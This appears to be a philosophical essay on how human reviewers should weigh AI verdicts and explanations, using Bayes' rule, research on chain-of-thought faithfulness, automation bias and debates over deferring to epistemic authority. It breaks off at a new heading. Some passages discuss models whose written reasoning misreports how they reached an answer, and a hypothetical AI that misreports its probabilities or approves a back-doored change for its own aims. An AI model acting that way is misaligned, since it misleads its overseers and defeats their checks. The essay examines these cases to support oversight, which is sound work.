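# When human overseers should revise their beliefs on the strength of AI explanations

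## What an overseer decides when an AI explains itself

An overseer is a person, usually an expert, whose job is to judge whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Radiologists do this with software that marks possible tumours, loan officers with credit scores, and programmers with systems that write or review code. Many of these systems now produce both a verdict, which is the answer or recommendation, and an explanation, which is anything the system offers to support the verdict, such as an argument, cited evidence, a highlighted region of an image, or a proof. The overseer has to decide how far the verdict should change her mind, and whether the explanation should change it further. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor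 from someone pretending to be one.

Suppose a reviewer at a software company must judge whether a change to how the company's website stores uploaded files is safe to release. She reads the change, dislikes a few things about it, and thinks it 40% likely to be unsafe. That figure is her credence, the probability she assigns to a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. It is also her first judgement, meaning the conclusion she recorded before seeing anything from the AI. An AI reviewing system then returns the verdict "unsafe". In the past, the system has correctly judged 90% of unsafe changes and 90% of safe ones.

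Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. In the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A credence of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 2:3. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The system returns "unsafe" for 90% of unsafe changes and 10% of safe ones, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying 2:3 by 9 gives 18:3, or 6:1, which is a credence of about 86%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 changes like this one, 400 are unsafe, and the system flags 360 of them. The other 600 are safe, and it flags 60 of those. So 360 of the 420 flags are correct, which is about 86%. If the verdict had been "safe", her credence would have fallen from 40% to about 7%.

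All this holds only if the verdict is independent evidence. The condition is easy to misread. It does not require the system's verdicts and the reviewer's opinions to be unrelated, since two competent judges will often agree simply because both are tracking the facts. What it requires is that, among unsafe changes, the system is no more likely to return "unsafe" for the ones that worry her than for the rest, and likewise among safe changes. Goldman works out what happens when this fails. Suppose two judges, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is

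P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)

and the right-hand fraction is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is the slavish follower of a guru, Y agrees with X whether or not H is true, both halves of that fraction equal 1, and Y adds nothing. Y need not even be slavish. Someone who goes along with X 80% of the time, or 40%, adds nothing either, so long as the rate is the same when X is right and when X is wrong.

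If the reviewer's 40% came from an older scanning tool's warning, and the AI takes that warning as input and mostly repeats it, her credence should stay near 40% however good the AI's average record looks. Alternatively, the AI may have already taken full account of everything she noticed. Its verdict then screens off her evidence, meaning that her evidence tells her nothing more once she knows the verdict, and multiplying her 2:3 by 9 counts some of that evidence twice. Most real cases probably lie somewhere between full independence and either of these extremes, and the reviewer will rarely know where.

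### Testimony, argument and report

The system now gives its reasons: the new code builds the storage location from the file name that the user typed, and nothing removes the characters that mean "go up one folder", so a user could overwrite files outside the upload folder. The reviewer can treat this explanation as testimony, as an argument, or as a report of what produced the verdict, and it can succeed in one role while failing in another.

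Testimony is a statement that the hearer believes on the strength of its source. Philosophers disagree about what entitles her to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes reductionists, who require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, from non-reductionists, who grant a default right to believe what people say unless something tells against it. An overseer can hardly rely on the default right, because her job is to look for reasons. The system's 90% record is a reason of the kind reductionists require. Such a record can be obtained even in fields where the answers are hard to judge at the time. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse, which only a specialist can predict, though anyone standing outside on the day can check the prediction. Similarly, a flaw that nobody could confirm in March may be plain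 by June, after an intruder has used it.

The record covers only the system's verdicts, though, so a reviewer who trusts particular statements like "nothing removes those characters" is relying on accuracy that nobody has measured. The system could reach the right verdict nine times in ten and still get the particulars wrong much more often than one time in ten. Testimony is also easily undercut by learning what the speaker couldn't see. Goldman imagines a man in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone describes the passing traffic. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The reviewer would be in his position if she learned that the system had received only the changed lines of code and not the file where an earlier safety check would be.

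The force of an argument, by contrast, does not depend on who offers it. In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, the hearer comes to believe the conclusion because she has her own grounds for accepting the premises and for inferring the conclusion from them. If the reviewer opens the code, sees the typed name going into the storage location, and finds no cleaning step along the route, she knows about the flaw herself. She would know it equally well if an intern, or a system that is right half the time, had pointed it out. Each premise she confirms has its own likelihood ratio, separate from the verdict's ratio of 9.

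Goldman doubted that laypeople could often check an expert's argument for themselves, since most of its premises are "esoteric", meaning that a person outside the field cannot assess them. Overseers are usually inside the field, so they can check more of the premises, but some take much longer than others. The reviewer can confirm in seconds that the code uses the typed name. To confirm that nothing cleans it, she has to read every function the name passes through, which might take an afternoon. If she skips that step, she is accepting one of the argument's premises on the AI's testimony.

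Goldman allows overseers to judge an arguer partly by performance. He thinks a debater who rebuts every objection, and whose own points go unrebutted, probably knows more, and he calls this indirect argumentative justification. He treats quickness and smoothness as far weaker signs, because coaching produces them too. The problem is worse with language models. People have long taken a fluent explanation as a sign that the speaker understands the subject, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that this habit will mislead them if systems can produce compelling explanations without the competence behind them. In the experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

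Taken as a report, the explanation describes what led the system to its verdict. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, reserve the word "explanation" for this role. They study chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out before answering, and call it faithful when it correctly describes the causes of the answer. Each step must matter, meaning that negating it would change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps, which rules out reasons composed after the fact, and the account must include every important cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that this is not strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning correctly.

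A faithful report would help the reviewer by showing what the verdict was based on. If the system flagged the change because of the file name, the verdict rests on something relevant. If it flagged the change because of the programmer's note reading "quick fix", which the reviewer had already seen and counted against the change, the verdict should shift her belief by much less than that factor of 9.

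An AI's explanation can be a good argument for its answer without fully reporting how the AI reached it. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, added 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues recount, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. The model's own explanation was that it had added the digits and carried the one, as taught in school. This justifies the answer of 95 but leaves out the lookup. An explanation can also contain an error that doesn't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues describe models that work out one side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, carry on with the correct value of 13. A reviewer who finds a false step in an explanation has therefore refuted the argument, but the answer may still be right.

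It is harder to say how often these reports are wrong. Researchers tested models from early 2025 by planting an answer in the question and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These models are now old, and Barez and colleagues note a caution that such tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and also evidence that some models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. That would make written reasoning more faithful on hard problems than on easy ones. Many researchers do not make this distinction. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025 rested a central claim on the written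 reasoning being a true account.

### Calibration and discrimination

To handle this well, the reviewer needs two separate abilities. Calibration is the match between her stated confidence and how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about 40% of the changes she rates 40% likely to be unsafe will turn out to be unsafe. For oversight, discrimination is the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that the two can differ widely. A system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

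People can also be well calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer believes every verdict with 90% confidence, from a system that is right 90% of the time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that she detects, is zero. Partial discrimination still forces a large trade-off. Yona and colleagues simulate a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding the less confident answers means discarding 52% of the correct ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured both the calibration and the discrimination of people's confidence in AI answers.

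### Automation bias and its opposite

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It produces errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives examples from the cockpit. Pilots make an error of commission when they shut down a healthy engine because an automated checklist told them to. In one simulation, 75% did so, compared with 25% with a traditional checklist. Pilots make an error of omission when they let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm sounded, even though the discrepancy was visible on the instruments. The software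 reviewer makes an error of commission if she blocks a safe change because the system wrongly called it "unsafe", and an error of omission if she releases a dangerous one because the system posted no comment, even though her screen showed a failing test.

Both definitions require contrary evidence to be within the person's reach. Jovchevski and colleagues interpret "reach" as what someone in that role could recognise with proper effort, so a reviewer with four minutes per change and no access to the rest of the code may be wrong without being biased. They distinguish two forms of the bias by what the person does with the evidence. In weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, a reviewer follows the system without consulting the evidence. For example, she never opens the function that cleans file names, although it is one click away. In strong automation bias, which they regard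 as unwarranted deference, she opens the function and sees that it cleans the name, but still marks the change unsafe because the system labelled it unsafe.

The strong form may just be good sense. The reviewer in the opening calculation leaned towards "safe" and switched after seeing a contrary verdict, exactly as Bayes' rule recommends. Jovchevski and colleagues answer this objection with a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, though without much confidence, and then defers to a scoring system's "high risk" label. The officer knows that the applicant has an irregular income and that the system's data underrepresent such people. They say that if the decision turns out wrong, it was biased, however unsure the officer was. The example is persuasive, but the bad outcome adds little to it, because a reviewer who correctly holds 86% credence will still be wrong about one time in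 seven through no fault of her own. The loan officer is at fault because he knew of a weakness that bore on this case and still gave the label its usual weight.

Automation bias is a form of over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. The reviewer risks under-reliance, or rejecting the AI when it is right, if she keeps her estimate at 40% with no reason to doubt that the verdict is independent. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause. If the system is still 90% accurate but only 1 change in 100 is unsafe, then among 1,000 changes it will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99. After eleven false alarms for every real one, a reviewer may well stop reading the flags, even though each flag still multiplies the odds that a change is unsafe by 9.

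### Believing and approving

Whether the reviewer should approve the change depends on the costs of a wrong decision as well as on her credence that the change is unsafe. Suppose the verdict had been "safe" and her credence had fallen to 7%. If releasing an unsafe change would cost the company fifty times as much as holding back a safe one, the expected costs of approving and withholding are equal at a credence of about 2%. She should therefore still withhold approval, even though she now believes the change is probably safe.

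People also act on systems they do not believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which scores defendants on their likelihood of reoffending, predict behaviour particularly well. They preferred to use the tools anyway, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Physicians face similar pressure from NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, because departing from its recommendations can mark them as overprescribers. An overseer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the AI persuaded her. To find out whether it did, someone has to ask for her credence as well as her decision, and compare them with her first judgement.

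### Three views of the decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Linda Zagzebski's version of preemption, the view that a recognised authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons. If the AI has earned that standing, the reviewer's misgivings about the code no longer count as reasons. On the total evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy defend for human authorities, the AI's judgement is one reason, possibly a very strong one, that she should weigh with all her others. The third view, closest to what Goldman calls direct justification, is that she should revise her belief only as far as she can check the AI's explanation.

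## Letting a more reliable AI's judgement replace one's own

Joseph Raz developed preemption as an account of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out both versions before arguing against them. Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry, and she may worry about a fine, but if she takes the law as an authority, she still has these considerations but doesn't count them towards what she should do. Zagzebski calls the law's demand a preemptive reason, and a reviewer can treat an AI's verdict as one too.

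Zagzebski's condition for granting someone this standing is fairly easy to meet. The reviewer has to judge, using her faculties as well as she can, that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead her to the truth than working the matter out herself, or that the borrowed belief is more likely to survive her own later reflection. McMyler observes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski's initial cases concern someone who trusts another person's way of arriving at beliefs more than her own, and do not involve expert testimony. That kind of trust can rest on a record of results, which an overseer often has. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls preemption by AI systems "AI preemptionism". He rejects it, but he thinks it is more tempting than the original because some narrow systems are more accurate than human experts and don't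 get tired.

### The track-record argument

Raz considers someone who gives an authority's judgement extra weight without always deferring to it. Suppose the reviewer can identify a range of cases in which she is wrong more often than the AI. She makes up her own mind first, then adds some extra weight to the AI's side where they disagree. Her error rate falls to the AI's in the cases where she ends up agreeing with it, but stays as high as before where she keeps her own answer. So if she has no other relevant information, she can reach the AI's level only by deferring every time.

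Numbers make the point more sharply than Raz did. Say the AI is right about 90% of changes and the reviewer about 75%, and their errors are independent, so that whether one of them errs on a change has nothing to do with whether the other does. All changes then divide up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| **Reviewer wrong** | 22.5% | 2.5% |

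The reviewer and the AI disagree on 30% of changes, and the AI is right in three quarters of those cases. If she overrides it in a third of the disagreements, choosing them no better than chance, she corrects 2.5 errors per hundred changes and introduces 7.5. Her accuracy is then 85%, compared with 90% if she always defers to the AI.

Zagzebski cites experiments in which people make a similar mistake and rats don't. A light flashes green 75% of the time, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People predict green about three-quarters of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time. If an AI is right in three out of four disagreements, a reviewer who therefore sides with it in three out of four will also be right only 62.5% of the time.

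Lackey thinks it is easy to find a better policy than obedience, such as following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers with a point from Thomas Grundmann that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that their certainty often comes from ignorance of the field. The disagreement can't be settled without figures. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of changes, and the reviewer trusts herself on the 200 in every 1,000 that she is certain about and the AI on the other 800. If she is right about 95% of the changes she is certain about, the policy gets 910 right, against 900 for the AI alone. If she is right about 85% of them, it gets 890. The policy is better only if she is right about more than 90% of them, and she can't tell whether she is from how certain she feels.

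Arnon Keren, who also defends preemption, noticed that one can also outperform the authority by suspending judgement in some of the cases where the two disagree. If the reviewer does so in all of them, she gives a verdict on only 70 changes in 100, but she is wrong about just 2.5 of those 70, or 3.6%. This is sensible in a software company, because someone else can review the other 30, though a philosopher may object that suspending judgement on a question is not the same as getting it right.

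Lackey also argues that the track record supports obedience but not preemption. A reviewer could keep weighing all her own reasons and find, every time, that the AI's verdict outweighs them. Her answers would be the same as if she had set her reasons aside. Hexsel replies that this works for verdicts but not for credences. Any weight she gives her misgivings will move her away from the AI's credence and towards one she has reason to think less accurate.

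Hexsel is right that her misgivings will move her, but whether that is a mistake depends on how much evidence they provide. If her errors are independent of the AI's, her misgivings provide some. When she and the AI agree, the chance that they are right is 67.5 out of 70, or about 96%. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is 75%. A strict preemptionist who adopts the AI's average reliability is 90% confident in both cases, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. The track-record argument therefore supports siding with the AI's verdict but doesn't settle how confident she should be, and her confidence can change what she should do. Suppose half of all changes are unsafe and releasing an unsafe one is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, so that she should release only when the risk is below about 9%. Even when the AI returns "safe", the preemptionist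 puts the risk at 10% and so releases nothing. A reviewer who takes her own judgement into account puts the risk at 3.6% when she also thinks the change is safe, and releases it.

### When the AI has already used her evidence

It is generous, however, to assume that her errors and the AI's are independent. If her evidence adds nothing once the AI's verdict is known, adjusting for it again counts it twice, a mistake Keren warns against. Suppose she is worried about an outdated software library. The AI took the library into account in arriving at 90%, but she adds her own worry and moves to 93%. If 93% were the better figure, the AI should also move to 93% on learning that one more, less skilled person had seen the library and worried about it.

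Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, base their defence of preemption on this kind of case. They hold that an authority's belief gives a layperson an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on some piece of evidence rather than evidence for the opposite conclusion. If a thermometer reads warm, for example, learning that it is broken is a reason to disregard the reading but doesn't show that the room is cold. On their account, a layperson who learns what the authority believes typically gains reason to think that the belief results from a better evaluation of the evidence she has, so she can no longer rationally rely on her own evaluation.

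The full version of their view, as Hexsel sets it out, has two exceptions. The reviewer may still use evidence that she has reason to think the AI ignored, such as a server log it never received. She may also use evidence from outside the AI's field, such as overhearing the programmer boast about hiding a back door, a secret way into the system. The AI's skill at reading code gives it no advantage in judging the boast.

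With these exceptions, the view is much more plausible than Zagzebski's, but it doesn't apply well to overseers. Hexsel restricts it to laypeople facing someone with far more evidence and skill, and a reviewer who is right 75% of the time is not a layperson. We can infer from the AI's 90% accuracy that it does better than her on average, but not that it has evaluated everything she has on this change, and evaluated it better.

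Bokros, whose model of deference Lange cites, tries to settle the dispute by asking which policy has the highest expected accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, as measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between the credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. If the reviewer adopts the credence of a judge with higher expected accuracy, her own expected accuracy rises to the judge's. Bokros argues that any other credence would lower it, because she could do better than the judge only if she could tell when the judge is wrong. If she could do that for some class of claims, the judge would not be an authority on those claims.

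Bokros allows an exception for new evidence. An amateur detective who finds a clue that the police lack should believe what the chief inspector would believe if she had the clue too. Bokros thinks this is rarely practical, because amateurs are bad at guessing what an inspector would conclude from a clue. With an AI system, it is often easy to find out, because the reviewer can give the system the server log and run it again.

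The more damaging difficulty is that nobody should be completely certain that another judge is superior. Bokros therefore proposes a weighted rule:

new credence = (AI's credence × probability that the AI is superior) + (own credence × probability that it is not)

If the AI puts the risk at 90% and the reviewer puts it at 40%, she should settle on 87.5% if she is 95% sure that the AI is the better judge, and on 75% if she is only 70% sure. She should copy the AI's estimate exactly only if she has no doubt that the AI is the better judge. So Bokros first defends deference but ends up conceding the principle to the total evidence view, though the practical difference would be small in most dealings with real experts.

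### Trusting the record without the reasons

A related position about medical AI appeals to a system's track record without treating the system as an authority. In Lange's summary, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in a 2021 article on "black box" algorithms in medicine that trust in an AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. A doctor could then rely on a well-validated system without knowing how it reached a diagnosis.

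Both this position and preemption leave explanations a small but useful role. Suppose the AI returns "unsafe" together with its account of the file-name flaw. If the reviewer is deferring to the AI's record, the account gives her no additional reason to believe the verdict, however persuasive it is. But it may show her whether the record applies. If the account makes clear that the AI never received the file containing an earlier safety check, she has found evidence the AI didn't consider, and even Constantin and Grundmann would let her use it. An explanation can also remove her reason for not deferring, by showing that the AI did examine the check she thought it had missed. On either view, it can't make her more confident in the verdict than the AI is. These uses require the explanation to report faithfully what the AI took into account, and a good argument for the verdict may not do that.

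### Deferring to an expert that doubts itself

Formal work on deference begins from a rule called Reflection, which tells you to adopt the expert's credences once you learn what they are. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, write it as

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

Here π stands for your credences, P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of credences the expert might have. The dot stands for any claim.

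Reflection contradicts itself if the expert is modest, meaning less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose the AI's opinions are the ones most worth following, but the AI is only 70% sure of that. Reflection requires the reviewer to suppose that these are the expert's opinions and then adopt all of them, including the 70% confidence that they are the expert's. But on that supposition, the probability that they are the expert's is 100%, so she would have to assign both 70% and 100% to the same claim. A system with no doubts about itself would avoid the contradiction, but one would hardly want to defer only to systems like that.

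The usual repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. This rule is consistent, but it allows deference to an expert known to be misleading. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert that always gives 80% to the wrong one of two possibilities. Someone undecided between the two can satisfy New Reflection for this expert while knowing that the expert would lose every bet at even odds.

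They propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring to have every decision made with the expert's probabilities rather than your own. In their example, you give 50% to each of two possibilities, a and b. If a is true, the expert gives a 90%. If b is true, the expert gives b 80%. The expert is modest because it is never certain which of these two sets of probabilities is its own. You can't follow Reflection here, because the expert gives a 90% only if a is true, so learning that figure should make you certain of a, not just 90% confident.

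You should still want the expert to decide for you. Suppose you must bet on either a or b, and you win 1 if you are right and lose 1 if you are wrong. On your own, you expect to make 0 whichever you choose. The expert always bets correctly, so you expect to make 1 by letting it choose. Its credences are also closer to the truth than yours, whether a or b is true. Your Brier penalty is 0.25 in either case, while the expert's is 0.01 if a is true and 0.04 if b is true.

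The condition your credences must meet for this to hold for every decision is Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X and E_π is yours. In words, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, yours should be at least t as well. The rule has to cover quantities, such as the cost of a failed release, as well as yes-or-no claims. Dorst and colleagues found, by computer, a case with three possible worlds in which a person trusts the expert about every claim, and even about every claim conditional on another, yet should not let it decide. A certain bet pays 29 in one world and loses 3 and 13 in the others. Every version of the expert would accept it, and the person expects to lose 0.26 by it.

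Total Trust is equivalent to preferring to use the expert's probabilities over your own for every decision. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, provided that a very wide class of measures counts as reasonable. Expecting better accuracy on a single measure is not enough, because Dorst and colleagues show that you can expect an expert to get a better Brier score on every claim and still not be in a position to defer to it.

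An AI's high average accuracy is a much weaker reason to defer to it than it looks, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an AI and a human reviewer check the same 1,000 proposed changes, of which 100 are unsafe. The AI catches 40 of the unsafe changes and passes 860 of the 900 safe ones, so it is right 90% of the time. The reviewer catches 90 and passes 660, so she is right 75% of the time. If releasing an unsafe change does 50 units of harm and holding back a safe one does 1, the AI's mistakes do 3,040 units of harm and hers do 740.

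Part of the problem is that a verdict depends on somebody's view of the costs. In the theory, the expert supplies only probabilities, and the person deferring supplies the values of the outcomes. Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving someone power of attorney, and their results assume that the attorney will choose by the client's interests. The results do not cover an expert that pursues its own aims, or one that reports probabilities other than those it holds. If the AI only weighs costs differently from the company, a reviewer can ask it for a probability and apply the company's costs herself. This does not work if the AI misreports its probabilities to serve some other aim.

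Deferring in this sense also does not require copying the expert's credence, even when the expert has no self-doubt, if the question is a limited one such as whether a change is safe. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, in which the AI's credence that the change is unsafe is 100%, 60%, 60% and 0%. The change is unsafe in the first situation and in one of the two middle ones. If the reviewer learns that the AI's credence is 60%, hers should be 50%. She would still rather base the decision on the AI's credences than on her own starting credence of 50%, but she does better still by correcting its 60% to 50%.

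### Objections, and whether AI makes them worse

The best-known objection to preemption concerns a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. If the doctor's judgement replaces the patient's reasons, the patient seems to have no reason left to refuse. Zagzebski replies that the patient trusts his belief that nobody should take so many pills more than his belief that the doctor is an authority, so he may drop the second belief. Lackey objects that the advice strikes the patient as outrageous only because of everything else he knows about pills, and that comparing advice with one's other knowledge is just weighing evidence.

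Bokros defends Zagzebski's answer by reading the requirement as a conditional, that if you regard someone as superior on a question, you defer to them on it. You can comply either by deferring or by ceasing to regard them as superior. A patient who is 99% sure of the doctor's authority, but 99.9999% sure that he shouldn't take the pills, should stop regarding the doctor as superior on that question. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, is more cautious. He points out that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so outrageousness alone is no reason to reject one, and he argues that preemption leaves laypeople the means to reject some of them but not all. On these replies, the patient can avoid taking the pills, but only by using his own evidence about pills to decide whether to listen to the doctor. I think Lackey is right that allowing this gives up most of what made the preemption view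 distinctive.

Lange argues that AI makes uncritical deference worse because a system's general success encourages users to assume it has already considered whatever they know, and so to discard reasons it never had. Few errors in software review are as obvious as the 4,000 pills. More typically, the AI calls a change safe when the danger depends on a file it didn't see. That verdict is plausible, so it wouldn't prompt a reviewer to reconsider the AI's authority.

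Lackey's next worry is entrenchment. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's beliefs will survive her reflection better than beliefs she forms by thinking for herself, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. Zagzebski's standard would count her deference as rational. Constantin and Grundmann can avoid this result because they require good reason to think that the authority is an expert, and the group's own teaching hardly provides one. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI because a system can shape what its users see in ways they don't notice, and because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. This lack of warning signs fits an image classifier better than a current language model, which can state its confidence and write out its reasoning. But the system produces those signs too, so a company that wants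 good reason to trust its AI reviewer needs a record that the AI had no part in compiling, such as which releases attackers later broke into.

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey turns from mistaken authorities to malicious ones, and criticises the modified versions of preemption as well as the original. One of her examples, which Hexsel recounts, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical standing to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. When a patient objects, he assures her that what he is doing is standard practice, which is a question within his expertise. If his judgement preempts hers, she has to set aside her own reasons for thinking otherwise.

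Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and the doctor does not believe what he is telling the patient. Even if the rule required only good reason to think that he believed it, his conduct gives her plenty of reason to think he is lying. This is a fair defence in this case, because the patient can see the misconduct for herself. It works much less well for someone overseeing an AI. Suppose the AI approves a change containing a back door, either because someone has tampered with the AI or because it has aims of its own. The main sign of the deceit would be a few odd lines of code. Those lines are evidence within the AI's field, and the AI has certainly read them, so under preemption the reviewer must disregard them. She could use them to question its honesty only by first trusting her own reading of the code.

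The remaining objection is that people who defer lose their own grounds for belief. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), argues that preemption gives especially bad results when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. If a reviewer traced a flaw through the code and then saw the AI flag it, she would have to replace her own reasons with the mere fact that the AI agrees. Lange adds that a human expert's reasons can usually be reconstructed, whereas an opaque AI may offer only an output, so a doctor who defers to it gives up her medical reasoning and gets none in return. Lange's objection is weaker for systems that explain their outputs, provided that the reviewer can check the explanations.

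Zagzebski answers that preempted reasons don't disappear. The reviewer still has them and can return to them if she stops trusting the AI. But Lackey also objects that someone who relies on an authority has no need to look for further evidence, listen to opposing views or work out how the facts fit together. If she later rejects the authority, she can go back only to the reasons she had before she began to defer.

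## Weighing the AI's judgement with one's own reasons

On the total evidence view, a reviewer who has traced a flaw through the code keeps that reason when the AI flags the same change, and the flag gives her a second reason. Lackey calls this treating the expert as an adviser, and her model is the expert witness. No court tells jurors that an expert's testimony replaces everything else they have heard. If it did, the jurors would have little to do, and they would be stuck whenever the prosecution's expert and the defence's expert disagreed. They could not adopt both opinions, and choosing the better supported one would require them to weigh evidence.

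An adviser must also be able to give reasons. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague read the test results and briefly told her the diagnosis, without the details. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey argues that she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. A reviewer who blocks a release only because an AI called it "unsafe" without explanation is in the same position when the programmer asks what is wrong with it.

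Lackey thinks people can recognise a good adviser even when they can't tell which expert is more reliable, because they can still judge who explains things clearly and answers questions thoughtfully. This is a poor way to choose between AI systems, because a language model can explain its verdict clearly whether or not the verdict is right. Lackey also accepts that a wholly unreliable person isn't an expert, however well they argue.

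Others who hold this view stress different benefits. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* proposes, as an alternative to preemption, an authority modelled on Socrates, who may not know the answer but helps people find new reasons and weigh their old ones correctly. An AI that pointed the reviewer to a function she had overlooked would help her in this way even if its verdict was wrong. Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, prefers an approach closer to that of John Locke, who described faith as assent to a proposition "upon the credit of the proposer". Those who hold the view also differ over how far to reject preemption. Jäger's 2022 survey of the debate places Lackey among those who think it is never appropriate. Jäger and Dormandy allow it in some circumstances, such as when a person has no idea of the answer and knows the authority to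 be highly reliable.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange applies the total evidence view to AI and gives a rule for when to defer. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if any of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
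4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

If an overseer has reasons that the AI missed, she can give them to the AI and ask again, or weigh them against its conclusion herself. Otherwise, she defers to the AI.

The word "otherwise" reinstates most of what preemption required. Suppose the reviewer dislikes how a change handles errors. The AI has read the same lines, the task is within its domain, it has no history of trouble with such code, and nobody else has looked at the change. None of the four conditions holds, so she defers, and her dislike has no effect on what she believes, even though the total evidence view was supposed to give it some weight.

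Preemptionists can also accept most of his exceptions. Constantin and Grundmann already let people use evidence that the authority ignored or that lies outside its field. Zagzebski lets a person stop treating someone as an authority after losing confidence in them. According to Jäger, Grundmann also allows laypeople to reject a claim because other authorities dispute it.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to explain the exceptions. In an example from Constantin and Grundmann, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. They accept that the layperson may weigh what she saw, but only because she now has an equally good way of answering the question, which takes it out of the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the same would follow if she did see the comet, so the astronomer would lose authority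 by being proved right. On Lange's view, a reviewer who has attacked the upload page herself can count the result alongside the AI's verdict without the question leaving the AI's domain, and the AI remains a good source on security.

Lange's conditions are also all-or-nothing, but evidence comes in degrees. Suppose a security specialist, who is right about 80% of safe changes and 80% of unsafe ones, calls the change safe. The AI's verdict of "unsafe" multiplies the odds of danger by 9, and the specialist's verdict of "safe" divides them by 4. If all the errors are independent, the reviewer's odds of danger rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a probability of 60%. Under Lange's rule, she has to decide whether 80% is "comparably reliable" to 90%. If it isn't, the specialist's opinion has no effect. If it is, she doesn't defer to the AI, but the rule doesn't specify what she should believe instead.

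### Whether an overseer can tell that a condition holds

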